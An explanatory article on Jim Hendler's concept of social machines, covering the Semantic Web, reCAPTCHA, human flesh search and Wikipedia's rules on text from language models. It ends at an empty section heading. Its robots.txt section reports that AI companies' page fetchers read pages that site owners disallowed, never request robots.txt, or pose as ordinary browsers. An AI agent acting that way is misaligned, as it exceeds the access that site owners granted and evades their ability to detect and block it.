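# Jim Hendler's idea of social machines

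## What Hendler means by a social machine

A social machine is a system in which people and computers together carry out a social process, such as writing an encyclopedia or mapping a disaster as it unfolds. People contribute knowledge and judgement, and the computers store and combine these contributions and enforce some of the rules. Hendler's idea includes the claim that computing does the most good when it supports large groups of people, who can then deal with problems that neither a person nor a program could handle alone, and that engineers can learn to build such systems deliberately.

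Jim Hendler is an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State who has argued for the idea of social machines since the 2000s. He is also one of the originators of the Semantic Web, a set of Web standards for publishing data so that programs can combine it and draw inferences from it. He is a former chair of the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. He took up that post in 2021, according to *Jim Hendler*, a page by his research group, the Tetherless World Constellation.

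### Where the term comes from

The phrase "social machine" is much older than the Web. Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues found it in the title of an 1846 tract by Captain William Allen, which they discuss in *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (2019), the book of a six-year British research programme on the subject. Allen wanted schools, regiments and prisons to improve themselves by having their members judge one another's conduct, because he thought the members knew things about each other that no superior could find out. In 1968 the novelist Norman Mailer used the phrase as an insult for a future that would remove all irrational human conflict.

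Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, gave the term its present meaning in *Weaving the Web* (1999), which he wrote with the journalist Mark Fischetti. He observed that social life is full of constraints and procedures, and that computers could take over the tedious part if people used them to create "abstract social machines", processes in which "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". He expected that anyone would then be able to invent new social processes, and that these would multiply quickly. A blog is a fair example. Bloggers and commenters write, while the software dates and files the posts and alerts bloggers when others link to their posts.

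Ten years later, *From the Semantic Web to social machines* (Hendler and Berners-Lee, 2009) turned the phrase into a research problem for AI. The paper went online in 2009 and was printed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the next year (Hendler and Berners-Lee, 2010). Hendler and Berners-Lee counted Wikipedia, blogs and the social networks of the day as very early social machines, limited by working largely in isolation from one another. They expected better designs to emerge through use, not from a single company or project. Scientists, schoolchildren, activists and other communities would need tools to build, share and adapt their own social machines. Hendler and Berners-Lee hoped these communities would take on problems ranging from cancer and climate change to a social issue on the south side of Chicago.

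A social machine depends a good deal on its people. Many sites run the same wiki software as Wikipedia but have attracted hardly any users. The program can't explain that difference, so writers on the subject usually count the rules, policies and organisation around the software as part of the machine.

### The Semantic Web and linked data

Hendler and Berners-Lee proposed the Semantic Web to overcome the isolation. On the ordinary Web, a link joins one document to another, and somebody has to read both to learn how they are related. The Semantic Web standards let a publisher state the relation in a short statement made up of a thing, a relation, and another thing or a value. Each thing has an identifier that is valid across the Web and has the same form as a page's address. Linked data is data published this way with shared identifiers, so that anyone can join separate datasets.

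Suppose a British hospital publishes a list of the drugs each ward gives out, including paracetamol. An American agency publishes a table of drug interactions, which lists acetaminophen as a drug that can strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same substance, but a program that compares the words will find no match. If both publishers attach the same identifier to the substance, say drug:0042, a program can combine the hospital's record that ward 7 gives out drug:0042 with the agency's record that drug:0042 interacts with warfarin. It can then list the wards where a pharmacist should check for patients on warfarin. If another source states that warfarin is an anticoagulant, the program can also answer a question about anticoagulants, even if neither publisher foresaw the question and neither of their datasets contains the word.

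Hendler and Berners-Lee saw this as one more step in a series. The Internet had freed programmers from thinking about cables, and the Web had freed them from thinking about which computer held a document. With the Semantic Web, programmers could also stop thinking about documents and refer directly to a person, a chemical or an agreement.

Joining two tables does not make a social machine, because it doesn't involve people doing anything together. Hendler and Berners-Lee conceded that researchers had done very little work on how the new standards would connect people, and most of their technical proposals, on matters such as trust and rules for using data, were meant to address this.

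### Three meanings in Hendler's own usage

Hendler uses the term "social machine" in different senses, and his lecture slides give three. It can be a livelier name for social media analytics, the use of computers to study what people post and share. It can refer to machines entering our social life. It can also mean networks of machines that support networks of people who act on the world.

The differences between these senses matter when someone wants to know whether social machines work. An analyst who counts hashtags is observing a social process from outside, and the count may be excellent even if nobody achieved anything together. Another sense is machines in social life. Hendler and Mulvehill (2016), in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their book, describe computers as becoming "active participants in our social sphere", and a talking assistant with a single user would fit that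 description. Only the sense with networks of people requires many participants and a result outside the computer.

Ushahidi is a good example of a social machine. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, a blogger suggested putting eyewitness reports of the violence on an online map, and within days people could send reports to a website by email and text message. According to Shadbolt and colleagues, the map covered incidents that had appeared nowhere else. Others used the software after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where relief workers needed to know what was happening and where.

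Hendler's later claims about AI rely on this sense of people acting with the support of machines, but they fit it more loosely than the shared name suggests. In *Social Machines*, Hendler and Mulvehill (2016) argue for partnership using the examples of chess teams that are half human and half computer, and a doctor whose computer searches the medical literature for a rare disease. The doctor's case involves no network of people. Both examples are hybrid human–AI systems, in which people and an AI system each do part of a shared task. The success of a hybrid system may be little evidence of how well a crowd of ten thousand volunteers would do, and the crowd may do well at a task that a doctor with a computer does badly.

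### reCAPTCHA as a test of the definition

Berners-Lee's division of labour seems natural for blogs but is much harder to apply to reCAPTCHA, one of the most widely used systems ever to combine human and machine effort.

A captcha is a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated programs, typically a string of distorted characters for the visitor to type. In *reCAPTCHA* (*Science*, 2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated that people typed more than 100 million of these a day, and set out to use that effort to digitise old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. Where they disagreed, or produced something not in the dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious and showed it to a website visitor, next to a control word whose correct reading was already on record. A visitor who typed the control word correctly was presumably human, and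 the system recorded their other answer as a guess at the suspicious word.

Each human answer then counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two matching human answers were therefore enough if at least one program had produced the same reading. Otherwise, a third person had to agree. About two thirds of the suspicious words needed only two human answers.

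On 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, containing 24,080 words, the system got 99.1% of the words right, which meets the accuracy professional transcribers usually guarantee. A standard text-recognition program alone got 83.5% right. In the system's first year, people solved 1.2 billion of the puzzles and deciphered more than 440 million words, which von Ahn and colleagues estimated was equivalent to 17,600 books. The general technique, called human computation, is to give people small tasks that computers do badly and use a program to combine the answers.

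Mark Fischetti, Berners-Lee's co-author on *Weaving the Web*, called reCAPTCHA an "embryonic social machine" in *The Web Turns 20*, an anniversary article for *Scientific American*. Yet it does not fit the formula in his own book, in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that reCAPTCHA reverses these roles. "Creative" seems too strong a word for a program that counts votes, but they are surely right about the people, who do clerical work two words at a time.

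Visitors also did not have to know that they were helping, and it is hard to say how many did. Von Ahn and colleagues found many blog posts praising reCAPTCHA, and believed that some users put up with it more willingly because it served a purpose. But a woman who had met the two words while signing up for a Gmail account in 2014 sued Google, which by then ran the service, alleging that it got free labour out of its users without telling them what the second word was for. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016). The ruling does not settle what users knew, because at that stage of a lawsuit the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a legal claim.

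Awareness is an awkward criterion because it would make the same puzzle on the same page part of a social machine only for visitors who had read about the project. A more useful difference between reCAPTCHA and Ushahidi is that people solve captchas to get an email account, without interacting with one another or having a say in what the system is for.

### Narrower and wider definitions

In *Social Machines*, Smart and Shadbolt found no agreement on what the term means. Researchers could readily name examples, such as reCAPTCHA, but found it much harder to say what they had in common. Smart and Shadbolt thought the split between creative and administrative work was too restrictive. Somebody writing an academic paper thinks partly through notes, drafts and other aids, so it is artificial to reserve the creative part for the unaided human. They preferred to say that people and technology make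 complementary contributions to a joint process, and they called both the people and the technology "participant machinery". In Galaxy Zoo, for instance, volunteers classify galaxies for astronomers, which the website cannot do alone and the volunteers could not do on that scale without it. The definition covers only Web-based systems with several human participants, and Smart and Shadbolt noted that sites where people merely browse do not seem to qualify.

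About five years later, Shadbolt was less happy with the mechanical language. In their 2019 book, he and his colleagues insist that people are participants in a social machine, not components of it, and they look mainly at how much the participants communicate. Wikipedia's editors have to engage with each other's work. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, know that they belong to a larger effort but don't need to talk to each other, although they have set up their own forums to do so. Visitors solving a reCAPTCHA do not interact at all, and Shadbolt and his colleagues conclude that little is gained by studying such a system as a social machine. They also disagree with Hendler and Mulvehill about machines that can handle social situations, because having social skills does not mean that a machine is made up of social relations. They do not require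 a social machine to use computers, and they include the *Oxford English Dictionary* from its beginnings in 1857, when volunteers answered appeals for examples of how people used words.

In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) define a social machine much more broadly, as any machine in which people and technical artefacts interact to perform a task that no single part could easily perform. This includes moving assembly lines, bureaucracies such as post offices and banks, auctions, markets and voting schemes. The participants need not control or understand the process, and on an assembly line it doesn't matter who does a job as long as it is done in the same time and the same way.

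Cristianini and Scantamburlo distinguish two ways to design a social machine. The designer can tell people what to do and reward them for it, as a factory does, or let them pursue their own ends in a setting where their actions together produce something else. In the ESP game, another of von Ahn's inventions, two strangers look at the same image and try to type the same word. They play for fun, and the matching words serve as labels for the image. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite an estimate that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

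So wide a definition has the great advantage of drawing attention to power. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe YouTube's recommendation system as an autonomous social machine. Viewers supply the information it runs on by watching, but they do not steer it, and its goal, such as more clicks or sales, need not be the goal of any of them. This is easy to overlook with Berners-Lee's formula, which is based on the assumption that people have the interesting part. The wide definition also lets researchers use what economists know about incentives and sociologists know about bureaucracy, instead of treating every website as a novelty.

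A definition that includes post offices and markets makes Hendler's claim too easy, because people knew without the Semantic Web that such systems can do what individuals cannot. The definition also leaves out what Hendler and Berners-Lee cared about most, which was that communities should be able to build and change these systems for themselves. Assembly-line workers have no such power, so a productive assembly line is not evidence for their view. Testing it requires looking at systems where many people contribute to a shared purpose and have some say in the rules. By that standard, reCAPTCHA is better described as human computation, a technique that a social machine may well include. Hendler and Berners-Lee themselves wanted to use human computation to organise human knowledge, by breaking the work into steps small enough that it would be easy to find people to do them.

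## What the 2010 paper said social machines would need

Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted each community to be able to build its own social machine, because they thought no single set of rules could suit them all. A patients' support group and a club of amateur astronomers, for instance, need very different rules about who may see what. Joining up the isolated social sites of 2009 would therefore take more than putting them all under one set of rules.

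For this reason Hendler and Berners-Lee described the technology that communities would need to make social machines, rather than a finished one such as a website for curing cancer. Besides the building tools, they asked for engineering principles and for an extension of the Web that would state the social conditions attached to information and guarantee that people met those conditions when they used it. The guarantee was the most ambitious of these demands, and most of the AI problems in the paper come from it.

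### Small steps from messy knowledge to shared data

A program can combine what people know only if somebody has put that knowledge into a form programs can read. Specialists can do this by writing a large ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted AI researchers to work instead on how finely they could divide the job among ordinary people.

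One example of a small step comes from a game called SpotTheLink. Players see an entry from DBpedia, a version of Wikipedia's content published as linked data, and try to agree on the class in an ontology that fits it best. When they agree, the game records a link between the entry and the class. The players don't need to know any logic, but somebody still has to design the ontology, and thousands of small contributions can easily fail to produce a usable whole. DBpedia had an entry for every county in the United States, but DiFranzo and Hendler (2013) reported in a review of such systems that no program could list them all, because many labels were inconsistent or missing.

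### Rules that programs can check

A machine-readable policy is a rule about the use of data, written so that a program can check whether a use complies. Suppose a photographer lets teachers copy a picture but forbids anyone to sell it. A human reader can learn this from a sentence under the picture, but a program that assembles a textbook from thousands of pictures needs the rule in formal terms, together with facts about who is copying the picture and why. Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted rules like this for copyright, privacy, trustworthiness, and the unspoken expectations people have when they share something. These expectations are presumably the hardest to formalize, since nobody has written them down.

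On the Web, rules and facts from strangers also have to work together, and some of them will conflict through error, disagreement or malice. This is a serious problem for classical logic, in which a single contradiction proves every statement. Suppose one dataset records that Ana agreed to share her medical records, and another records that she did not. If the first record is true, then so is the statement "either Ana agreed or anyone may sell Ben's records", because an either/or statement is true when at least one part of it is true. The second record rules out the part about Ana, so a program using classical logic must conclude that anyone may sell Ben's records, although neither dataset mentions Ben.

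The amount of computing required is also a problem. In a logic rich enough to express realistic policies, the work can grow exponentially with the number of rules. If each extra condition doubles the cases a program has to examine, 50 conditions produce more than a thousand trillion cases. Some logics are even undecidable, which means that no program is guaranteed to answer every question in them.

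Logicians had developed systems that limit the effects of a contradiction, but Hendler and Berners-Lee knew of none shown to work at the scale of the Web. They suggested better ways to control how a program searches for conclusions, more computing power, and logics in which a statement holds only within a stated context.

### Context and the emergency medical record

Context matters because the same act can be wrong in one situation and right in another. Hendler and Berners-Lee gave the example of an accident victim whose medical records are in a hospital's system. The emergency staff treating the victim would not normally have the right to see the records, and getting permission may take too long. Staff often treat such patients without the records, which can lead to complications or death.

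With a context-aware policy, the staff would ask for the record and the program would find that the ordinary rule forbids access, with an exception for emergencies. It would have no way to check the victim's condition, so it couldn't tell whether the exception applied. It would warn the staff that opening the record is illegal unless somebody's life is in danger, and that it will log the access, but it would let them override the control and read the record. The hospital could later check the log against its record of the accident and punish anyone who had opened the record without an emergency.

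This design leaves the judgement to the people at the scene, who know most about the situation. Its weakness is that the check comes afterwards. If a curious employee clicks through the warning to read a neighbour's record, the hospital can discipline the employee but can't make the information private again. The design also depends on somebody reading the logs, and Hendler and Berners-Lee did not say who would read them or how often.

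They also wanted contexts for scientific disputes. Their example was climate change, where most scientists took the measurements as evidence of human influence while others used the same measurements to argue for different causes. If each group's interpretation has its own context, a program can store both without running into the contradiction problem. Readers can then see which assumptions lead to which conclusion, though they would still have to decide for themselves which group is right.

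### Provenance and accountability

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed. A pharmacist who gets a warning based on one organisation's drug list and another's table of interactions needs to know which source to question if the warning looks wrong. Keeping this record is difficult because it has to survive whenever a person or program copies the data or combines it with other data. Hendler and Berners-Lee pointed to early systems that could trace a conclusion back to its sources and explain which rules had produced it.

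They also saw provenance as a way to detect misuse. In their view, conventional access controls and cryptography had failed to protect privacy and copyright on the open Web. They thought many social machines would have to rely on information accountability, which means making uses of data visible so that misuse can be penalized, instead of only blocking access.

The paper's working example was robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which pages on a site should be left alone by crawlers, the programs that fetch Web pages automatically. The file has the same name and location on every site, so a crawler can read it first and skip those pages. The file can't force a crawler to comply, but the server logs every request and the network address it came from. If the log shows that a crawler fetched a forbidden page, the site owner can block its address from the whole site.

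Hendler and Berners-Lee admitted that most people couldn't use even this simple mechanism. Someone whose pages are on a university's or company's server usually can't read the logs or edit the file.

### What the proposals rested on

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its evidence for accountability is mainly prototypes, including programs that could check whether a particular use of data complied with realistic policies. Hendler and Berners-Lee described this work as largely small in scale. They also admitted in a footnote that the article was biased towards their own laboratories' work, and apologised for leaving out much related work. The paper is therefore fair evidence that some of the parts could be built, but very little that communities would use them or get more done as a result.

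Three years later, DiFranzo and Hendler looked at work combining the Semantic Web with human computation. The results were modest. Human computation systems were still isolated from one another. A volunteer who moved between them had to open a new account and start again without a reputation, and the data was hard to reuse. Systems built on Semantic Web standards shared their data better, but most were standalone, single-purpose applications with users in the hundreds. In one, SpotTheLink, players came back for a second or third round over 40% of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample was small.

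There had been little progress on provenance either. By then the network of linked open data contained more than 295 datasets, on subjects from medicine to government, and over 63% had no provenance metadata. None of the systems in the review concentrated on supplying it. Hendler's frank assessment suggests that the isolation he and Berners-Lee had complained about in the 2010 paper was not going to disappear just because the standards existed.

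### robots.txt and AI crawlers

AI companies' bots have since put the robots.txt example to a much harder test. The companies use crawlers to collect text for training models, and page fetchers to load a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Fetches prompted by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, according to a figure cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026).

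Many site owners have tried to use robots.txt, an old standard, to restrict the new AI crawlers. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found that about 7% named at least one AI crawler. They also set up their own server and found that ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, opened addresses that the file disallowed. At the time of the study, published in October 2025, OpenAI still promised in its documentation that this fetcher would obey robots.txt.

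OpenAI removed the promise that December, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all its crawlers respect the file. The disagreement is partly about what the rule means, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to check robots.txt before showing a page to its user.

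Chen and colleagues tested several of these services between September and November 2026 by asking them questions about pages on two sites the researchers ran. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it fetched, and OpenAI's never requested it. The files on the test sites allowed everything, so the experiment couldn't test whether fetchers would obey restrictions, but a fetcher that never reads a site's rules can't knowingly follow them. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether xAI's fetcher read the file, because it presents itself as an ordinary browser.

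TollBit, a company that monitors crawlers and charges them for access, has counted violations on a larger scale. Its *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the figure reached 30% by the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. For the first half of 2026, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden addresses on European sites. That figure uses a different measure and different sites, so it doesn't show that behaviour improved. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every request to a forbidden page as a violation even if the operator never promised to stay away. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but the server tests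 by Cui and colleagues leave little doubt that violations happen.

Server logs revealed all these violations, which is the purpose Hendler and Berners-Lee gave for keeping logs. Detection has also become easier for people without technical skills. In June 2026 Microsoft added a feature to Clarity, its website analytics tool, that shows site owners which crawlers have broken their sites' rules, PPC Land reported.

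Punishing the crawler is much harder than it was in the 2010 example. An owner can block a crawler by address only if it uses a few recognisable addresses, and xAI's requests came from over a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues could identify the requests only because they had put a tag in each test address. Only 38 of 100 sampled requests came from hosting companies, so blocking every source might well shut out human readers too.

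The log also doesn't show what happens after the first visit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all store pages and use them to answer other customers' questions, so one logged visit may lead to one answer or to thousands. Training data has a similar problem. Cui and colleagues found text from sites that restrict AI training in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from pages collected by a separate organisation, Common Crawl. They also found 5,880 conflicts between the rules that sites had set for AI companies' own crawlers and for Common Crawl's. Blocking only an AI company's crawler does not keep a site's text out of the company's model. This strongly supports the demand that provenance should travel with data, which robots.txt does little to meet.

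Blocking a crawler can also hurt the site's owner more than the crawler's operator. Almost no site fully blocks Googlebot, which serves both search and AI. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* attributes this to the visitors Google sends. PPC Land cites a Rutgers and Wharton study in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

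Standards bodies have tried to improve the rules themselves. In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet, set up a working group to let publishers say how AI systems may use their content. The group expected to finish that September, but participants raised basic objections. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so a preference about "AI" is rather like a preference about which programming language somebody uses.

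The group then turned to purposes. The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, edited by Keller and Thomson (2026), covers only two, which are training models that generate content and search that sends people to the original. It drops an earlier version's category for AI output shown to users, which would have covered chatbot answers. The draft handles contradictions more simply than anything Hendler and Berners-Lee considered. Unless there is some other way to settle a conflict, one statement that forbids a use outweighs any number that allow it. Contradictions therefore can't lead to absurd conclusions, but the strictest party gets its way. Keller and Thomson say the vocabulary does not ensure that anyone will follow a preference, and the working group had not yet agreed on the text.

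Cloudflare has gone further, because it can refuse a request before it reaches the site. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced separate controls for search, training and "agent" crawlers, a category that includes page fetchers. For domains new to its service, Cloudflare has blocked training and agent crawlers by default on pages with advertisements since 15 September 2026. It also gives a trusted status to crawlers that identify themselves honestly, and withdraws it from any that it catches abusing a site's stated preferences. More than 20% of Web domains use Cloudflare, so losing this status affects a crawler on far more sites than a block by a single owner does.

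The trusted status is close to what Hendler and Berners-Lee had in mind, but with a much heavier penalty. The default block applies to a whole category of crawler, whether or not a particular one has misbehaved, so it is ordinary access control, which they had hoped accountability would make less necessary. Their case for accountability holds up in one respect, because a rule that nobody can enforce becomes optional once people gain by ignoring it. But their example worked because crawlers were easy to recognise and took little effort to turn away, and neither is true of many AI crawlers. A large company in the middle of the network now does the enforcing, whereas Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted communities to run these mechanisms for themselves.

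Hendler and Berners-Lee expected the technology to need legal support, and legislators have started to provide some. New York's legislature has passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the governor had not yet signed when TollBit (2026) described it in early August.

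## What studies of working social machines found

While Hendler and Berners-Lee were writing about social machines that engineers might build, Hendler was also studying human flesh search, a social machine that nobody had designed. In this practice, which began in China, crowds of Web users pool online and offline knowledge to identify a person or settle a question. The name comes from a question-and-answer forum that opened in 2001 on Mop, a Chinese entertainment site. "Flesh" refers to the people who do the searching in place of a program. Unlike visitors solving a reCAPTCHA, these people know what they are working towards and can discuss it with one another.

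### How a human flesh search runs

*A study of the human flesh search engine* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2010), which Hendler co-authored, was the first comprehensive empirical study of human flesh search. That May, Hendler said the group had studied 450 cases and that all but 12 were in China, according to The Dartmouth's *Speaker tackles social communities* (2010). No other country had more than three. He added that the count for the United States depends on the definition. For example, *Hunted by the Crowd* (Pan, 2012), a dissertation on human flesh search, describes an American case that worked in the same way, although nobody called it human flesh search. In 2008, an engineer in Philadelphia posted pictures of a suspected burglar on his blog. Users of the news site Digg traced a man who had ended up with the engineer's stolen games console and pestered him until he gave it back.

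A search usually starts with a forum post that gives a clue, often a photograph, and offers a reward in the forum's virtual currency. Readers reply with what they know, or add to the reward. Some post blank replies to move the thread to the top of the list, because most forums put the thread with the latest reply first. People who live nearby or know the subject may then investigate offline, and news reports bring in more readers.

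Besides the famous cases, Pan followed many ordinary threads on Mop. In one, a woman offered 2,000 units of Mop's currency for help finding her unfaithful husband. The reward was low, but her thread was the most popular on the forum the next day. One reader added 20,000 units, another promised 50,000, and a resident of the city of Ningbo offered to keep an eye out. None of them gave any information about where the husband was, and two days later the thread had disappeared.

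### Who does the work

The 2010 study mapped the replies in two typical episodes to show who contributed what. Most participants were linked only to whoever had started the thread, forming a star, while a few people passed information between groups. Two episodes are a small sample of hundreds, and three of the researchers, without Hendler, soon tried the same method on a much larger scale.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Crowd-Powered Search Groups*, identified 487 episodes between 2001 and November 2010. They could still find the original discussions for only 200, and only 98 had replies they could trace from one user to another. These 98 episodes contained 904,823 posts from 397,583 user accounts on 11 sites.

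Of these accounts, 94.8% had only replied to the opening post and had received no replies. Zhang and colleagues called their owners casual participants. They kept a thread visible and spread the news but did not take part in the search. The remaining 20,813 accounts were only loosely connected. Fewer than 10% of them belonged to the core, in which a chain of replies leads from any member to any other. Earlier research had put the figure for Wikipedia's community at 82%.

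The busiest participants also had different roles, which nobody had assigned. The people whose posts others cited most, those who cited others most, and those who connected separate groups were mostly different people. This is good evidence for one part of Hendler's idea, that a crowd can divide up a complicated job without a manager, although a small part of the crowd did most of the work.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that people collaborated more on local and specialist forums than on the big national ones. They relied partly on network density, the share of all possible links that exist. Density tends to fall as a network grows, so it is a poor way to compare forums of different sizes. A person who replies to three others has replied to everyone else in a group of four, but to hardly anyone in a group of 10,000. The average number of links per participant is a fairer measure. It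 was 4.2 on a forum for pet lovers and 3.1 on one for photographers, compared with 2.8 and 1.8 on the two leading national forums, Tianya and Mop, but it was only 1.3 on a second photography forum. Their more convincing evidence is that members of local and specialist forums started and organised most of the offline investigations.

In reply data, one person may also appear under several accounts, and a link shows only that somebody answered a post, not whether the answer was a useful clue or an insult.

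### Why people join

Links between accounts also can't explain why people take part. *The Chinese “Human Flesh” Web* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2014), which Hendler also co-wrote, therefore combined an analysis of searches and networks with a survey of participants' motivations.

Pan had put the question to visitors to Mop's search forum over four days in March 2011. The 158 people who answered could give more than one reason: 68% chose helping others, 43% fun, 37% serving justice, 34% earning the forum's currency and 23% making friends. Pan nevertheless calls fun the primary motive in the abstract. These figures do not support that, though people may well prefer to describe themselves as helpful.

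About 86% of the respondents were male and three quarters were 25 or younger. Only four considered themselves very experienced searchers, which fits the large share of casual participants in the network study. The sample is also biased, because respondents chose to take part and Pan paid each of them 1,000 units of Mop's currency. The payment probably attracted people who wanted the currency, so the 34% may be too high.

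### Exposing wrongdoing and harassing people

In the earliest well-known search, in 2001, a Mop user posted a photograph of a woman and claimed she was his girlfriend. Other users recognised her as a model and published her personal details to prove him wrong, according to The World of Chinese's *sins of the flesh* (2018). The search exposed his false claim but also violated the privacy of a woman who had done nothing wrong.

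Some later searches ended in criminal convictions. A farmer presented digital photographs of a South China tiger in the wild, where the animal had long been thought extinct, and provincial officials vouched for them. Users of a photography forum gave technical reasons to think the pictures were fake. After nearly eight months of argument, a Tianya member found a New Year poster with the identical tiger, and a court sentenced the farmer to two and a half years in prison for fraud. In 2008, Web users noticed that a housing official in Nanjing wore a watch worth about $14,000 and smoked cigarettes that cost $22 a pack. The authorities investigated, and he was sentenced to 11 years for taking bribes.

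Web users turned the same methods on a Beijing advertising agent whose wife had killed herself after he pressed her for a divorce. Pan recounts that, within days of a friend publishing the wife's diary online, they had spread his address, telephone number and identity number. Angry crowds stood outside his parents' home for weeks. He lost his job, then lost his next one when people called there too. He sued, and a Beijing court penalised one website and the man who had put up the diary. It cleared a second website, which had deleted his details when he asked. More accurate searching would not have helped him, because the crowd had identified the right man.

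Misidentification is a separate danger. Hatton (2014), in *China's internet vigilantes and the 'human flesh search engine'*, reported for the BBC that after a driver in Urumqi spat on a homeless man, strangers began telephoning a part-time taxi driver in the city in March 2013 to berate him. Witnesses had noted only the first few digits of the number plate, which can match many cars.

Zhang and colleagues took a fairly favourable view of the practice. They pointed out that the largest group of active participants in their data, 2,607 accounts, had worked on corruption cases, and that the third largest had looked into faulty products and false claims. They did not mention that the second largest, with 2,499 accounts, had pursued people over sexual relationships or behaviour. They also left out the episodes they classed as "net mobs", because many of those discussions had been deleted, so their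 data is weakest on the searches that did the most harm.

Nobody knows how often searches succeed or pick the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues found their episodes by browsing the Web and reading the news. *The mediated and mediatised justice seeking* has a later and larger database of 1,265 cases of online vigilantism in China from 2006 to 2018, but it includes only cases that the media covered. Searches that fail quietly or ruin somebody unknown are less likely to appear in either collection. Researchers have also studied the targets less than the searchers. One exception is *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), which is based on interviews with 18 volunteers whose personal information others had exposed on Chinese social media. These interviews can show in detail what exposure does to people, but not how common it is.

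Human flesh search is a social machine with no settled way of governing itself. It has no procedure for checking an identification before people act on it, and targets have no way to appeal to the crowd. Regulations from the Cyberspace Administration of China have banned the practice since March 2020, which protects corrupt officials as well as private people.

### Wikipedia's rules and AI-written text

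Wikipedia has many more rules. Programs called bots help enforce them. The best known, ClueBot NG, learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or acceptable, and it undoes obvious vandalism, often within seconds. Volunteers check the list of recent changes for what the bots miss, and they can restore good edits that a bot has removed. Editors decide what belongs in an article using policies and guidelines they write themselves.

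*Don't Look Now, But We've Created a Bureaucracy*, a 2008 paper by Butler, Joyce and Pike that Hendler cites, documented how Wikipedia's policies and guidelines had multiplied and lengthened as the site grew. But the rules alone don't explain Wikipedia's success any better than its software does. In the talk that The Dartmouth reported, Hendler said that none of Wikipedia's hundreds of policies was especially important for building a successful site. A new site that copied the rules would still lack the thousands of people who know them, argue about them and apply them.

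AI-written text has tested this arrangement, because a chatbot can produce a plausible article in seconds and a volunteer may need an hour to check it. Such text is also much harder for bots to catch than obscenities. In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist. In March 2026, the editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for basic copyediting of an editor's own text.

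These rules depend on volunteers recognising the text. Someone who removes the obvious signs and checks the references may well escape notice, though the article will also do less damage. Still, the editors could change their rules when the problem changed, without waiting for a company to do it. Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted communities to have this kind of control.

### Participants who want different things

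Communities find it harder to agree on rules when their members want different things. In *Social Machines in Practice* (2016), Hooper, Bailey, Hendler and colleagues suggested defining a social machine by the problem it solves and asking whose problem that is. They thought a machine with several groups of stakeholders would probably need several sets of rules.

Their most detailed example is SkillsPlanner, a project to match people's skills with jobs in London's construction industry by combining open data. Ethos, the company that owns it, wanted to make money and relieve a shortage of skilled workers. Colleges wanted jobs for their graduates, building firms wanted subcontractors who could deliver, and the local council wanted jobs to go to its own residents rather than migrant workers. If a firm's best available subcontractor brings a crew from elsewhere, the firm can get what it wants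 while the council doesn't. Ethos's approach was to persuade each group to take part and then combine the data, which brings the groups together but doesn't settle who should get a job when their aims conflict.

Galaxy Zoo seems simpler because astronomers set it up only to get galaxies classified, but the volunteers wanted to do more than click on categories. One reported something odd in an image, and it turned out to be a previously unknown astronomical phenomenon. Hooper and colleagues credit the discovery partly to the site's design, which gave her somewhere to report something other than a classification.

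Hooper and colleagues drew on their own experience of building such systems and did not measure outcomes. Two of them had ties to projects they discussed. The paper is a useful list of what designers should think about, but it can't show that designers who follow its advice do better.

### The Web Science Observatory

Researchers often cannot get the data they would need to measure outcomes. Companies hold much of it, and the rest disappears, as it had for 287 of the 487 human flesh searches. To address this, Hendler and several colleagues proposed in *The Web Science Observatory*, a 2013 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, that research groups link their collections of Web data and analysis tools. Others could then find them, repeat a study or compare one system with another. Owners of sensitive data could limit access.

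Such an observatory would have helped with the lost discussions if someone had copied them before they were deleted. But a copy of a "net mob" thread also preserves the victim's address and telephone number, which the deletion had made harder to find. An observatory also cannot force a company to share its data.

### Platforms and economic incentives

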